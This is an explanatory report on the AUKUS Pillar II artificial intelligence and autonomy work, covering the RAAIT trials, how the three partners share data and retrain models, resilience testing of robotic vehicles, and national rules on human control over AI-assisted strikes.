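# The AUKUS Pillar II work on artificial intelligence and autonomy, and its aims

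## What the AI and autonomy work is and what it is meant to achieve

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which their leaders announced on 15 September 2021. It has two parts, called pillars. Under Pillar I, Australia will acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, first by buying American Virginia-class boats from the early 2030s and later by building a new class that it shares with Britain. Pillar II covers the joint development of other advanced military technology. The Australian Department of Defence describes Pillar II's mission as speeding up the development and delivery of such technology, "with a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives".

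Artificial intelligence has been part of Pillar II from the beginning. According to a White House fact sheet, by April 2022 the partners had set up seventeen working groups with members from all three countries. Nine dealt with submarines, and the other eight with undersea capabilities, quantum technologies, AI and autonomy, advanced cyber, hypersonic missiles and defences against them, electronic warfare, innovation, and information sharing. The House of Lords Library explains that a joint steering group oversees the working groups and a group of senior officials gives overall direction.

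The Australian department's 2026 list has only six areas: quantum, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonics. Nicastro (2024), in *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, a briefing for the US Congress, counted six groups that address technologies and two that address functions. The later list omits the two functional groups, innovation and information sharing. Both concern how the three countries work together, so a list of technologies would omit them whether or not the groups still meet.

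### What the technology does

Most of the AI in this work recognises objects in sensor data. A model is a program that has learned from examples to identify objects, such as a tank in an aerial image. Developers train it on many images in which people have marked the tanks, using a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its marks match theirs. Because the model depends on these examples, it may miss or mislabel a vehicle if an opponent brings an unfamiliar type or hides a familiar one under netting. Developers then need to add examples of the new target, retrain the model and load the updated version onto the aircraft or vehicle that needs it.

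Autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out a task without a person steering each step. It does not require machine learning, since a drone can follow a route using satellite navigation and a few fixed rules. Machine learning can also be used without autonomy, as when a model labels tanks in the video from an aircraft that a pilot flies by hand. The AUKUS work combines the two, so that a drone searches an area by itself while a model marks what its camera picks up. The military term for this finding, watching and identifying is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

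The official texts also repeatedly use the terms "interoperable" and "interchangeable". Systems are interoperable if they can exchange data and work together, as when an Australian drone sends its detections to a British headquarters. They are interchangeable if one country's component can replace another's. The three defence ministers gave an example from outside AI in the UK government's *AUKUS statement* (2024), which said engineers were fitting the British Sting Ray torpedo to the P-8A maritime patrol aircraft alongside the American Mk 54. The AI equivalent is a British model replacing the Australian one on an Australian drone. Interchangeability is more demanding than interoperability because the model has to work with another country's camera, computer and software.

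### Who does the work

The AI and Autonomy Working Group runs this part of Pillar II. Its main initiative, RAAIT (originally short for Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies), is both a development effort and a series of trials.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research body, organised the first trial in April 2023. Commodore Rachel Singleton of the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, which promotes AI across the armed forces, was the British lead of the working group in August 2024, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. Australia's main participant is the Defence Science and Technology Group, its counterpart to Dstl. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) named Robert Hunjet as the Australian programme lead for that year's trial, and Kimberly Sablon,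 the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, spoke for the American side.

The American contribution comes from more organisations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) lists three American participants: the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center. The British list for the 2024 trial has seven, adding the Army Research Laboratory, the Army's aviation and missile centre, the Navy's aircraft warfare centre and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which handles data and AI for the whole department. Companies work alongside the government scientists, including Blue Bear and Frazer-Nash for Britain and Boeing and its subsidiary Insitu for Australia. The first trial involved more than 70 people,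 so the core of the effort, at least then, was a research team rather than a large procurement programme.

### The stated aims, 2022 to 2026

The governments first set out a purpose in the April 2022 fact sheet. AI and autonomy would improve "the speed and precision of decision-making processes", keep the partners ahead in capability and help them defend against "AI-enabled threats". Early work aimed to get autonomous and AI-enabled systems adopted sooner and to make them more resilient "in contested environments", where an opponent interferes, for instance by jamming radio links or disrupting satellite navigation.

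After the 2023 trial, officials put more weight on the gains from pooling. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* uses the same sentence as the British release to say that sharing AI and the data behind it gives the three militaries access to the best AI, reduces duplicated effort and ensures interoperability. Both ministries also wrote of "robust, trustworthy" AI and of shared values of safe and responsible use, neither of which the 2022 paragraph had mentioned. In August 2024, Sablon described the benefit more concretely, saying the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data. Wider training data is useful because models often fail on terrain and targets absent from the data they were trained on, but she gave no measure of the improvement.

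The December 2023 wording is the most military. The Defence Ministers' *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023) said that RAAIT was delivering algorithms and machine learning to enhance force protection (keeping one's own troops and equipment from harm), precision targeting, and ISR. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2024), a parliamentary answer that January, repeated the list. The ministers also said they intended to integrate RAAIT into national programmes in 2024. Their description no longer included faster decisions or AI-enabled threats, and resilience remained only in the initiative's name.

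The fullest account of the scope came two and a half years later, and only because a member of the British Parliament asked for it. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), dated 10 June, the minister Luke Pollard described the RAAIT Project Agreement, the agreement between the three governments on which the initiative rests. Its aim is to help the partners perform complex operations with autonomous and AI systems, "with greater trust, operational effectiveness, and resilience". Pollard gave its scope in three parts:

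- to accelerate joint development and integration of the technology
- to evaluate and improve the resilience and dependability of autonomous systems
- to enhance interoperability and the partners' collective ability to deploy "winning" solutions

Compared with the earlier texts, this answer adds trust and interoperability to the work's formal purpose and again makes resilience a separate task. It also adds evaluation, which is important because it commits the partners to finding out how dependable the systems are as well as building them. It does not mention force protection, targeting or ISR.

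Targeting appears to have remained part of the work, although Pollard's answer does not list it among the aims. The Australian Department of Defence reports that AUKUS personnel used RAAIT technologies in simulated strike missions at an exercise in July 2025. Pollard was answering a question about the scope of one agreement, whereas the ministers in 2023 were announcing results, so some difference in wording is to be expected. Defence against AI-enabled threats was also one of the stated purposes in 2022, but it does not appear in the ministers' statements of 2023 and 2024 or in Pollard's answer.

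Many of the stated aims stayed vague. In nearly every version, the governments promised to "accelerate" development or adoption without giving the current pace. "Trust" could mean a soldier's confidence in a drone, a commander's confidence in a model's labels, or one government's confidence in software that another government wrote, and each would need a different test. Resilience and dependability come closest to being measurable, since a tester can count how many missions a vehicle completes with and without jamming. But none of these statements sets a threshold that an outsider could use to judge whether the partners had succeeded. None of the three main texts mentions human control, although the British account of the 2024 trial includes a commitment to "context-appropriate meaningful human control".

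### The agreement and the money

The name of the initiative has changed. Pollard's answer and the Australian department's account of the 2025 exercise both expand RAAIT as Resilient Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Technologies. This version lists autonomy as a separate subject from AI, whereas "resilient and autonomous" described the AI in the older one. The newer name fits the work better, although no official text explains the change. Officials also use both "Project Agreement" and "Project Arrangement" for what is evidently the same document.

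The three governments signed that document in 2024, according to an earlier answer under the same heading, the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026) of 2 June. They have published no exact date. The first trial and the ministers' announcement of RAAIT both came in 2023, so the partners were already testing the technology together before they signed this agreement.

There is no public budget for RAAIT either, and the nearest figures are American. DefenseScoop's *Allies’ plans for new AUKUS ‘innovation initiatives’ unveiled in DOD’s 2024 budget* (2023) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress for $25 million for five AUKUS innovation projects in fiscal 2024. The largest share, $10 million, was for payloads on uncrewed underwater vehicles. Another $5 million was for an "AUKUS AI Development Hub", a cloud service where the three countries could exchange data and run shared simulations. The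 hub plainly serves the same ends as RAAIT, but the request does not link the two. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's question about what Britain and Australia would pay.

HigherGov's *International Innovation Initiatives*, a commercial copy of the budget data, lists a request of $125.7 million for fiscal 2025, up from $25 million the year before. That budget line also funds a NATO programme to support new defence technology and other scientific cooperation, so the increase does not show whether AI funding grew. The Parliament of Australia's *AUKUS*, a chapter on the partnership, records that the Australian government's ten-year investment programme from 2024–25 does not specify exactly how much will go to Pillar II.

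### Where RAAIT ends and other AUKUS work begins

Maritime Big Play, which is easily confused with RAAIT, is a series of AUKUS exercises with uncrewed systems at sea. It aims to let the three navies operate each other's craft and share maritime data. In October 2024 operators in the United States controlled vessels near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators there controlled vessels off the American coast. In late 2025 more than 200 military personnel, scientists and industry staff tested around 30 capabilities on Australia's east coast. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead* (2026) lists a shared approach to command-and-control software and a common baseline for autonomous equipment among the organisers' priorities for 2026.

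The most recent exercise took place off Southern California in October 2026 and included both crewed and autonomous systems, according to *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026). Australia unveiled payloads there for two uncrewed underwater vehicles, Ghost Shark and Speartooth, and for an uncrewed surface vessel, the Bluebottle. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Australian Defence Ministers, 2026) gives supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones as examples of what the craft can deliver remotely. The release does not mention AI models, so it is evidence of progress with uncrewed craft but not of the partners' ability to share and retrain algorithms.

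Undersea warfare is another separate stream. It includes the first Pillar II "signature project", which the ministers announced on 30 May 2026. The project will supply payloads and supporting systems for underwater vehicles from 2027. The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) lists interchangeable payloads as the first phase, so the project shares an aim with RAAIT but has different products.

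Official sources are unclear about whether RAAIT includes the algorithms AUKUS scientists have written to help P-8A aircraft crews find submarines from underwater sound. The ministers listed the algorithms separately from RAAIT in 2023, and the Australian department files them under undersea warfare. But according to the British answer of 2 June 2026, they are part of the AI stream, and all of that stream's work is based on the RAAIT agreement. Both versions may be true if one agreement is the legal basis for several projects. The classification affects how successful RAAIT looks, because the algorithms are among the partnership's more advanced AI products. The name of an exercise does not show which project an activity belongs to, because Talisman Sabre in July 2025 hosted RAAIT, undersea and Maritime Big Play activities.

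Secrecy makes all of this harder to sort out. The ministers acknowledged in December 2023 that many Pillar II activities "remain classified", and they listed only what they had chosen to share. Even US lawmakers had to ask for basic information. Defense One (2024) reported that they wrote to the Pentagon in March 2024 with questions that included how it was handling the cybersecurity of the AI work and what role US Cyber Command had. The absence of public information is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. Disclosure can also take years. The partners had been testing payloads at Maritime Big Play for three years before the government unveiled the Australian ones in October 2026.

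## Shared algorithms: exchanging data and models between three militaries

Britain and the United States were exchanging military AI before AUKUS existed. In December 2020 they reached a four-year agreement, the Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration, to develop the technology jointly and share the results. The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the American side, and Dstl was the British partner. The two laboratories held their first demonstration on 18 October 2021 at sites in Rome, New York, and near Salisbury, England. It simulated a battle in which British and American brigades fought in neighbouring areas. According to Ripple's *US, UK research labs collaborate on autonomy, artificial intelligence*, the laboratories integrated 15 machine-learning algorithms, 12 British and American datasets and five automated workflows for training and retraining models.

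Each country supplied a tool. The American tool was a government-owned platform where developers could train and evaluate models, whatever software the models came from. The British tool was a set of "Model Cards", which describe the available models to help a commander understand them and pick one for the mission. Todd Robinson, who headed the British side, called the event "just the first step" towards trials of AI that can learn in the field.

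Thirty British and American specialists took a joint "AI toolbox" to an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in November 2022, where they trained models on data from both countries' drones and ground vehicles. In December some of them moved to Salisbury Plain and put the toolbox's algorithms on a swarm of British drones. They retrained a model at the ground station and updated it while the drones were in the air, which the Air Force Research Laboratory's *US, UK partnership demonstrates artificial intelligence technology* describes as "a first for the U.K."

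The first AUKUS trial, at Upavon, followed about four months later in the same part of England. EX2's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* lists Dstl, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research and engineering office among the participants, and all three had worked under the 2020 agreement. The official accounts do not say that one project grew into the other. The American articles on the agreement do not mention AUKUS, nor do the three governments' releases on Upavon mention the agreement. Britain and the United States also still work on AI and autonomy as a pair. In September 2026, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* reported a new partnership on the subject between their defence ministries.

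### How a shared model is made and passed on

Suppose the three countries want their drones to recognise one type of armoured vehicle. The governments have not published all the technical standards they use, so the requirements below are those that any exchange of data and models for this purpose has to meet.

1. The partners pool images in which people have marked the vehicle. They need a common file format, a common way of drawing the marks and a common list of names. If one country labels the vehicle "tank" and another "self-propelled gun", the model learns from examples that contradict each other.
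2. Developers train a model on the images. Another country can repeat or extend their work only if the training software runs on its computers and the developers kept a record of the images and settings.
3. Testers run the model on images that were not in the training set. They count the vehicles it finds, the vehicles it misses and the false alarms. Scores from different countries are comparable only if the testers use the same images and the same rule for what counts as a find.
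4. The developers describe the model's strengths and weaknesses on a model card. A foreign user may have little else to go on, so every card has to cover the same points, such as targets, terrain, camera and flying height.
5. Technicians load the model onto a drone, possibly another country's. The drone's computer has to read the file and run the model fast enough, and the camera has to deliver pictures in the format that the model expects.
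6. The drone flies and sends back new images with the model's marks on them. The people who receive them need to know when, where and with which sensor the drone took each picture, in a message format that all three countries' systems can read.
7. People correct the marks and add the new images to the training set, and developers retrain the model. They then have to test it again, because a model can get worse at old targets while it learns new ones.
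8. The team sends the new version to the other countries and to their drones. Everyone needs the same version numbers, a way to check that nobody has tampered with the file, and a way to go back to the old version if the new one fails.

One public standard for messages between sensors is the Integrated Sensor Architecture, which the US Army began work on in 2011. It lets soldiers and systems use a sensor without special preparation, whoever owns it. Flisi (2025), in *Common Knowledge*, reports that the Army is now developing it with the AUKUS partners, though she does not connect it with RAAIT. Christine Moulton, an official on the programme, told her that the partners could have more data than the network could carry or an operator could digest. Operators therefore receive only the data they request, such as data from one area. A message standard of this sort makes an Australian detection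 readable on a British screen, but the two countries may still use different labels for the same vehicle.

### Data, models and control

Official accounts use "sharing" to mean several things. Countries may share data, either as a live picture of what their drones have found or as labelled images for training. They may also share a finished model. Outside the drone trials, Dstl (2023) reported that British algorithms had processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. Britain can share algorithms in this way without sharing the recordings used to develop them.

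Sharing control means that an operator in one country steers another country's vehicle, as at Maritime Big Play. This requires common command messages and a reliable link, but not a common model, and the vehicle may have no machine learning on board. The UK government reported an exchange of "data and control" at Project Convergence 2024. A joint team there also retrained models, which is separate from sharing control.

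For training, the partners must choose between sharing images and sharing models. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, 2019) describes both options. In the simpler one, each partner offers training data and the others accept whatever they judge to be good and useful. In the more elaborate one, called federated learning, each partner trains a model at home and sends only the model. The recipients adapt it, accept all or part of it, and fuse it with their own. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019) explains that a military might prefer this second option because very sharp images can reveal how good a new camera is, and some data can reveal where a sensor is located.

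If a military shares a model but not the images it was trained on, the recipient cannot find mislabelled images and has to judge the model by its behaviour alone. The partners did share data at Upavon. Kimberly Sablon told the Australian Department of Defence in 2024 that they were building a system to "federate AI capabilities across the coalition", but she may have meant only that the three countries' tools would connect.

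### Upavon, April 2023

The trial took place at an airfield in Wiltshire, where delegations from the three governments watched the team of more than 70 at work on 28 April 2023. It used two types of drone, the British Blue Bear Ghost and the Australian-supplied Insitu CT220. The ground vehicles were a Challenger 2 tank, Warrior armoured vehicles, a Viking uncrewed vehicle, a hired FV433 Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an infantry fighting vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. The UK Ministry of Defence did not specify which vehicles were targets, but the Abbot and the OT-90 presumably were. Its release lists no American drone or vehicle, although it refers to "AI-enabled assets" from all three countries. The American contribution may have been mostly models, data and people.

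Robert Hunjet, the Australian scientist, described the procedure to Powell in *New global frictions drive push to AI world*. The partners shared data, built models and loaded them onto one another's aircraft. They had trained the models on overhead images and photographs of different land vehicles. During the trial, they retrained models to detect objects that the earlier versions could not, and uploaded the new versions while the drones were flying.

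According to Hunjet, people retrained the models and the drones then received the updated versions. The official phrase "live retraining of models in flight" could be misread to mean that a drone taught itself in the air. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) added that the retraining happened "at the edge", meaning close to the operation and not in a distant data centre.

The governments also differed over how new this was. The British ministry claimed "world firsts", including the in-flight retraining and the exchange of models between AUKUS nations, and the Australian department used the same phrase. The US Department of Defense wrote of "several firsts for the trilateral" in an otherwise very similar text. In the press, Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023) put "world firsts" in quotation marks and attributed the claim to the ministry, while Savage's *UK hosts inaugural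 AUKUS AI trial* repeated the claim for the retraining.

The American wording fits the evidence better. British and American specialists had already updated a retrained model in flight, on British drones, in December 2022. The Upavon trial advanced cooperation by adding a third country and putting models on another nation's aircraft, but the releases describe no technical difference that would make the retraining a world first. Exchanging models between AUKUS nations is not a meaningful world first either, because no other countries could have done it.

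### The Army Warfighting Experiment, March 2026

Three years later the partners returned to Salisbury Plain for the British Army's annual experiment with new equipment. The Australian Department of Defence's *capability achievements* dates it to March 2026. The first two of its three weeks were for preparation and planning. In the third, the three countries took turns flying missions near Copehill Down to test how well their systems passed data to one another.

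Soldiers from all three armies programmed the drones alongside scientists and engineers. An operator chose an area and a type of mission and launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The software divided the area among the drones, which scanned it and sent images back to the operator's device. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that it was "a pretty simple AI software".

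The main technical result was the sharing of live data. A British swarm sent the information it collected to a British server, which passed it on to an American and an Australian server. Each country therefore needs to connect its drones only to its own server, and the partners can concentrate on a common language between the servers. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) calls the sharing instant and the Australian department calls it "near real-time", but neither gives the delay in seconds.

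The three countries also shared training images. The British Army says a model needs thousands of them before it can reliably tell battlefield objects apart. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards, who helped enter the images, called the work "a mammoth task". Hing-Wah Kwok of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group said the teams could retrain models in the field and rapidly exchange them "through common standards", which he did not name.

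According to the Australian department, the models got better at spotting targets in difficult woodland and almost continuous rain as operators repeatedly identified and confirmed them. That is plausible, but a known weakness of the method is that operators who only confirm or reject the model's suggestions correct its false alarms but not its misses, because nobody marks the targets it failed to detect. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone also searched the images for missed targets.

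Ordinary soldiers had a larger part in the work than at Upavon, and more drones flew, though six is still a small swarm. For 2027, the British Army plans to mix real drones with computer-generated ones to reach the numbers it might use in combat.

### "Any combinations"

Sablon made the most ambitious claim about the shared pipeline after the 2024 trial. She said each nation used to build its own models from its own data and run them on its own platforms. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* quotes her as saying that RAAIT now allows "any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms". This is interchangeability in the strong sense. The Strategist's *Making the AUKUS partners interchangeable takes a defence ecosystem* (2024) reports that Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, set this as a goal in 2022.

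She did not define the four terms, and they overlap, because a trained model is the product of a dataset and an algorithm. They stay separate if "model" means the network that developers start from, "algorithm" means the procedure that trains it, and "platform" means the drone or vehicle that carries the trained network.

An illustration shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. Suppose that each country brings one dataset, one model, one algorithm and one platform. Without sharing there are 3 national chains. With full interchangeability, any of the three datasets can go with any of the three models, algorithms and platforms, which gives

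3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

Of these 81 combinations, 78 mix parts from at least two countries. A second dataset from each country would double the total to 162. These figures are invented for the example, but the real stock of parts is larger. The 15 algorithms and 12 datasets in the 2021 demonstration could form up to 180 pairs, not counting the choice of drone.

Each combination of model and drone may behave differently. A model trained on high-altitude images of dry grassland may do well on the Australian drone that took them but badly on a British drone flying low over wet woods. A good result for one combination is therefore only partial evidence about another, and each retrained version of a model needs testing too.

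Testers do not have to try all 81 combinations, because many would never be useful and a model that works with one camera will often work with a similar one. They also have little time in the field. Sablon also spoke of collecting data, training, testing and adapting to an unexpected threat in less than ten hours. She called this "a huge milestone", but she had just described the wider pipeline as a goal, so it is unclear how much of it the partners had achieved. Even if testers had all ten hours, they could spend only about seven minutes on each combination, so they would have to test a few likely ones and rely on model cards for the rest.

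Her claim was about what the pipeline allows. The Upavon trial and the patrol-aircraft algorithms show that some mixed combinations have worked, but the governments have not disclosed how many they have tried.

### What the partners gain and what they risk

Sharing labelled data saves labour. If a model needed 3,000 labelled images of a vehicle, three countries working separately would have to label 9,000 in total, but only 3,000 if they pooled their work. That saving is attractive given the Irish Guards pilot's remark about the size of the task. Some of it disappears if each country rechecks the others' labels or repeats their tests, and the governments have published no estimate of the hours or money saved.

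More varied data, the benefit that Sablon stressed, is probably worth more. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* argues in general terms that combining partners' differing data could improve models significantly. The team retrained its model when it moved from the Californian desert to Wiltshire in 2022, which also suggests that varied data is useful. But it helps only if the partners label it consistently. Differences between sensors can also mislead a model. If most pictures of one vehicle come from a single country's camera, the model may learn to recognise the camera's style instead of the vehicle.

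Secrecy rules limit what goes into the pool. Verma notes that coalition partners must share data within each member's security policies, often over low-capacity links. The images that would help an ally most, recent ones of an opponent's newest equipment, may be among the hardest to release. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, who leads the department's Pillar II work, named cyber security as one of the more pressing barriers to industrial cooperation. The partners were still holding workshops in 2026 on accreditation, the official approval of a company's computer systems. Export controls still cover some technologies.

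The official texts give least attention to the risk that a shared model spreads its errors. If one country mislabels the OT-90, every drone that runs the resulting model may misread it, whichever country operates the drone. Building three separate models would duplicate effort, but they would be less likely to fail on the same vehicle at the same time, and an operator could tell from a disagreement between them that something was wrong. A partnership that removes all the duplication loses that check. The partners could keep some of it with little extra work by training a second model on different data and comparing the two.

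### Accuracy

The official accounts of the 2021 demonstration, the 2022 trials, Upavon and the 2026 experiment contain no accuracy figures. Two figures would be a useful start, the share of real targets that a model finds and the share of its detections that are correct. If a wood hides ten tanks and a model marks twelve objects, eight of them tanks, it has found 80 per cent of the targets and about 67 per cent of its detections are correct. A claim that recognition "improved" could refer to either figure, and the other may have fallen.

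Bryce Barros argues in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief from the Australian think tank ASPI, that the partners should judge Pillar II by demonstrated performance against agreed operational requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first fielding, rather than by the number of demonstrations. For shared algorithms, the useful comparison would be between a model trained on one country's data and a model trained on all three countries' data, using the same drone and test images. The governments have a fair reason to keep current detection rates secret, because an opponent could use them to learn how often the drones miss. They have much less reason to keep secret how much pooling the data improved detection, particularly in a 2023 trial against a hired Abbot self-propelled gun.

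## Resilience and trust: withstanding attack and keeping people in control

Measuring how many tanks a drone finds on a quiet training area does not tell a commander what the drone will do when an opponent jams it, or who will answer for a strike on the wrong vehicle. The AUKUS governments tend to address these concerns together in a short list of adjectives. The Australian Department of Defence (2024), for example, wrote of fielding "robust, trustworthy and responsible AI and autonomy".

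A resilient system keeps doing its task under jamming, deception, damage or loss of communications. A dependable system does what its tests led users to expect. Responsible use means that people decide how to use the system and remain accountable for the result.

A drone that always lands when it loses its radio link, as described in its manual, is dependable because its users know what to expect. It is not resilient, however, because anyone with a jammer can end its mission. Another drone might keep flying through the jamming but misidentify lorries as tanks far more often than it did in tests. That drone is resilient in flight, but its users can't depend on it to identify targets. Its owners could still use it responsibly by warning crews about the fault and having someone check every identification. An army could also use a flawless drone irresponsibly by never settling who may approve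 a strike.

Trust is the user's attitude toward the machine. A crew that trusts a drone too little won't use it, and a crew that trusts it too much will stop checking its work. How much the crew should trust it depends on how the system performs in the conditions at hand, which is hard to know when partners can combine their parts in 81 ways, as in the earlier example.

### TORVICE, September and October 2023

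The partners' main public test of resilience was the Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE) trial, which examined how vehicles cope with attack, not how far soldiers trust them. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* (2024) reports that the US Army and Australian defence officials had already worked together on TORVICE before the AUKUS trial.

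Savage (2024), citing a Dstl spokesperson, reports that the trial ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Britain provided two Viking six-wheeled robotic vehicles. The United States provided a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with an autonomy system that the US Army had developed. The vehicles represented autonomous missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles on long-range strike missions, but carried no weapons.

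Australian scientists attacked the vehicles with electronic warfare, with lasers, and by interfering with position, navigation and timing. Electronic warfare of this kind usually means jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the radio signals between vehicles or between a vehicle and its operator. A laser can dazzle the cameras that a robot steers by. Attacks on navigation mostly target satellite signals. If an opponent blocks these signals, the vehicle loses its position but can detect the loss. False signals are more dangerous because they give the vehicle a wrong position that looks right. They can also upset its clock, which many radio networks need to stay synchronised. A vehicle equipped with cameras, motion sensors and wheel-turn counters can protect itself by checking the satellite position against them. The public accounts do not specify which forms of interference the scientists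 used or which defences the vehicles had.

According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024), the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and keep their network connections. Either can fail without the other, since a launcher may reach its firing point after losing its network or drive to the wrong place while still connected. The network also matters for human control, because nobody can call back a vehicle that no longer receives orders.

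The governments released almost nothing about how the vehicles performed. The department reported that the partners had "successfully demonstrated" the use of autonomy and AI "to test the resilience" of the vehicles, which confirms only that the test took place. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official, said the teams had carried out "rigorous red teaming", meaning that some of them played the opponent and looked for weaknesses. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) gives the purpose as identifying and resolving vulnerabilities. Neither account names a vulnerability that the teams found or fixed, or gives the number of missions, the share that succeeded or the strength of the interference.

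The scientists' comments add little. The Australian release quotes Shane Canney as saying that understanding robotic vehicles under attack "accelerates our collective know-how," and the American release attributes the same sentence to Peter Shoubridge. It is probably agreed wording and not either scientist's account of what happened.

Simple mission counts would have been useful. For example, if the vehicles had completed 18 of 20 missions undisturbed and 12 of 20 under attack, they would have kept two thirds of their normal performance. A second round after repairs would then have shown whether the repairs had worked. Secrecy about which attacks succeeded is reasonable, as it is for detection rates. One strength of the trial's design was that the attackers came from a different country from the vehicles' suppliers. The work also seems to have continued, since in August 2024 the UK government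 described tests of new ways to protect armoured vehicles from electronic warfare, laser and GPS attacks, the same threats as at Cultana.

### Project Convergence, February and March 2024

The published accounts of TORVICE cover driving and networking but no decision to strike a target. Such a decision was part of Project Convergence Capstone Four, a US-led exercise that the defence publication Janes dates to February and March 2024. The exercise is the best public evidence of how the partners expect people to control their AI.

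According to Inside Unmanned Systems, a British RedKite drone first searched for opposing forces with the help of a plug-in for the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application, and adjusted as it collected data. A second drone supplied detailed images as confirmation. The information went to the tactical operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" provided human oversight. An Australian XT-8 drone then carried out a simulated strike.

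The accounts differ slightly on who gave the order. According to GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems*, the officer authorised the strike after verification. Inside Unmanned Systems reports only that the officer provided oversight "prior to triggering" the XT-8. The two articles are so similar that they probably draw on the same release, and GPS World may have stated explicitly what the release only implied. In the British account, a human operator was also in charge of locating and destroying targets. A person almost certainly authorised the strike, but it is less certain that the AI officer could do so without a commander.

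Human judgement shaped the results long before the officer saw them. People had chosen the area to search, labelled the training images and set the confidence score at which the model would raise an alarm. A team on the ground also worked on the models during the exercise. The officer cannot undo a bad choice made earlier. If the score required is too high, the model raises no alarm for some tanks, so the officer never reviews them.

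For the objects that do come up, the officer's judgement depends first on the second drone's pictures, which must be sharp enough to tell a tank from a lorry and wide enough to show whether civilians are nearby. The pictures are much more useful if a person examines them than if another copy of the same model does, because the copy may repeat the first one's mistake. The published accounts do not make clear whether a person or a model examined them. The officer also needs to know how often the model is wrong in that kind of terrain, and needs the time and authority to refuse. The exercise could test only part of this, because everyone in the operations centre knew that a mistake would not kill anyone.

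### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any AUKUS trial, that a drone looks at 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Its model finds 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else.

10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms

990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50 false alarms

The officer therefore receives about 59 alarms, and only 15 per cent of them are targets. The tenth target never appears on the screen.

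The cause is the base rate, the share of targets among the objects that the drone sees. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were targets, the same model would give 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. This is a problem for trials, which can have a high share of targets because organisers who have hired armoured vehicles for a few weeks want the drones to find them. An officer who learned to rely on the model in a field full of tanks could be badly misled in farmland with one tank and a hundred tractors.

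The second drone helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first drone's. If it checks all 59 alarms with the same error rates, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 true alarms and only 2 or 3 of the false ones, so more than three quarters of the confirmed alarms will be real. But errors are rarely this independent, especially between models trained on the same pooled images.

### National rules on human control

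The British government wrote in its account of the 2024 trial that the AUKUS work ensures "context-appropriate meaningful human control". Control is not meaningful if a person presses a button without understanding what will follow. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount of control can vary, since a ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile while planners may have days to consider a strike on a bridge. The government did not explain what this required of the AI officer.

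The phrase is British, and the other two countries use different language in their own rules. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, compares them and traces the British wording to a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which called for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". A British directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight".

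The American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that commanders and operators must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must also review and approve some autonomous weapons. According to a Breaking Defense article on the rewritten directive, the Pentagon can waive that review for urgent military need, and no weapon had required the review by 2019.

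Whether the directive's stricter rules would apply to the 2024 sequence depends on how the directive defines an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the directive's test, which is whether the weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The 2024 sequence was semi-autonomous by that test if the officer chose the target rather than just approving whatever the model proposed. CSIS argues that officials still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions and should extend it to the software that directs them. In one AUKUS sequence, for example, someone who examined only the XT-8 would miss the model that found the target, which was on another drone.

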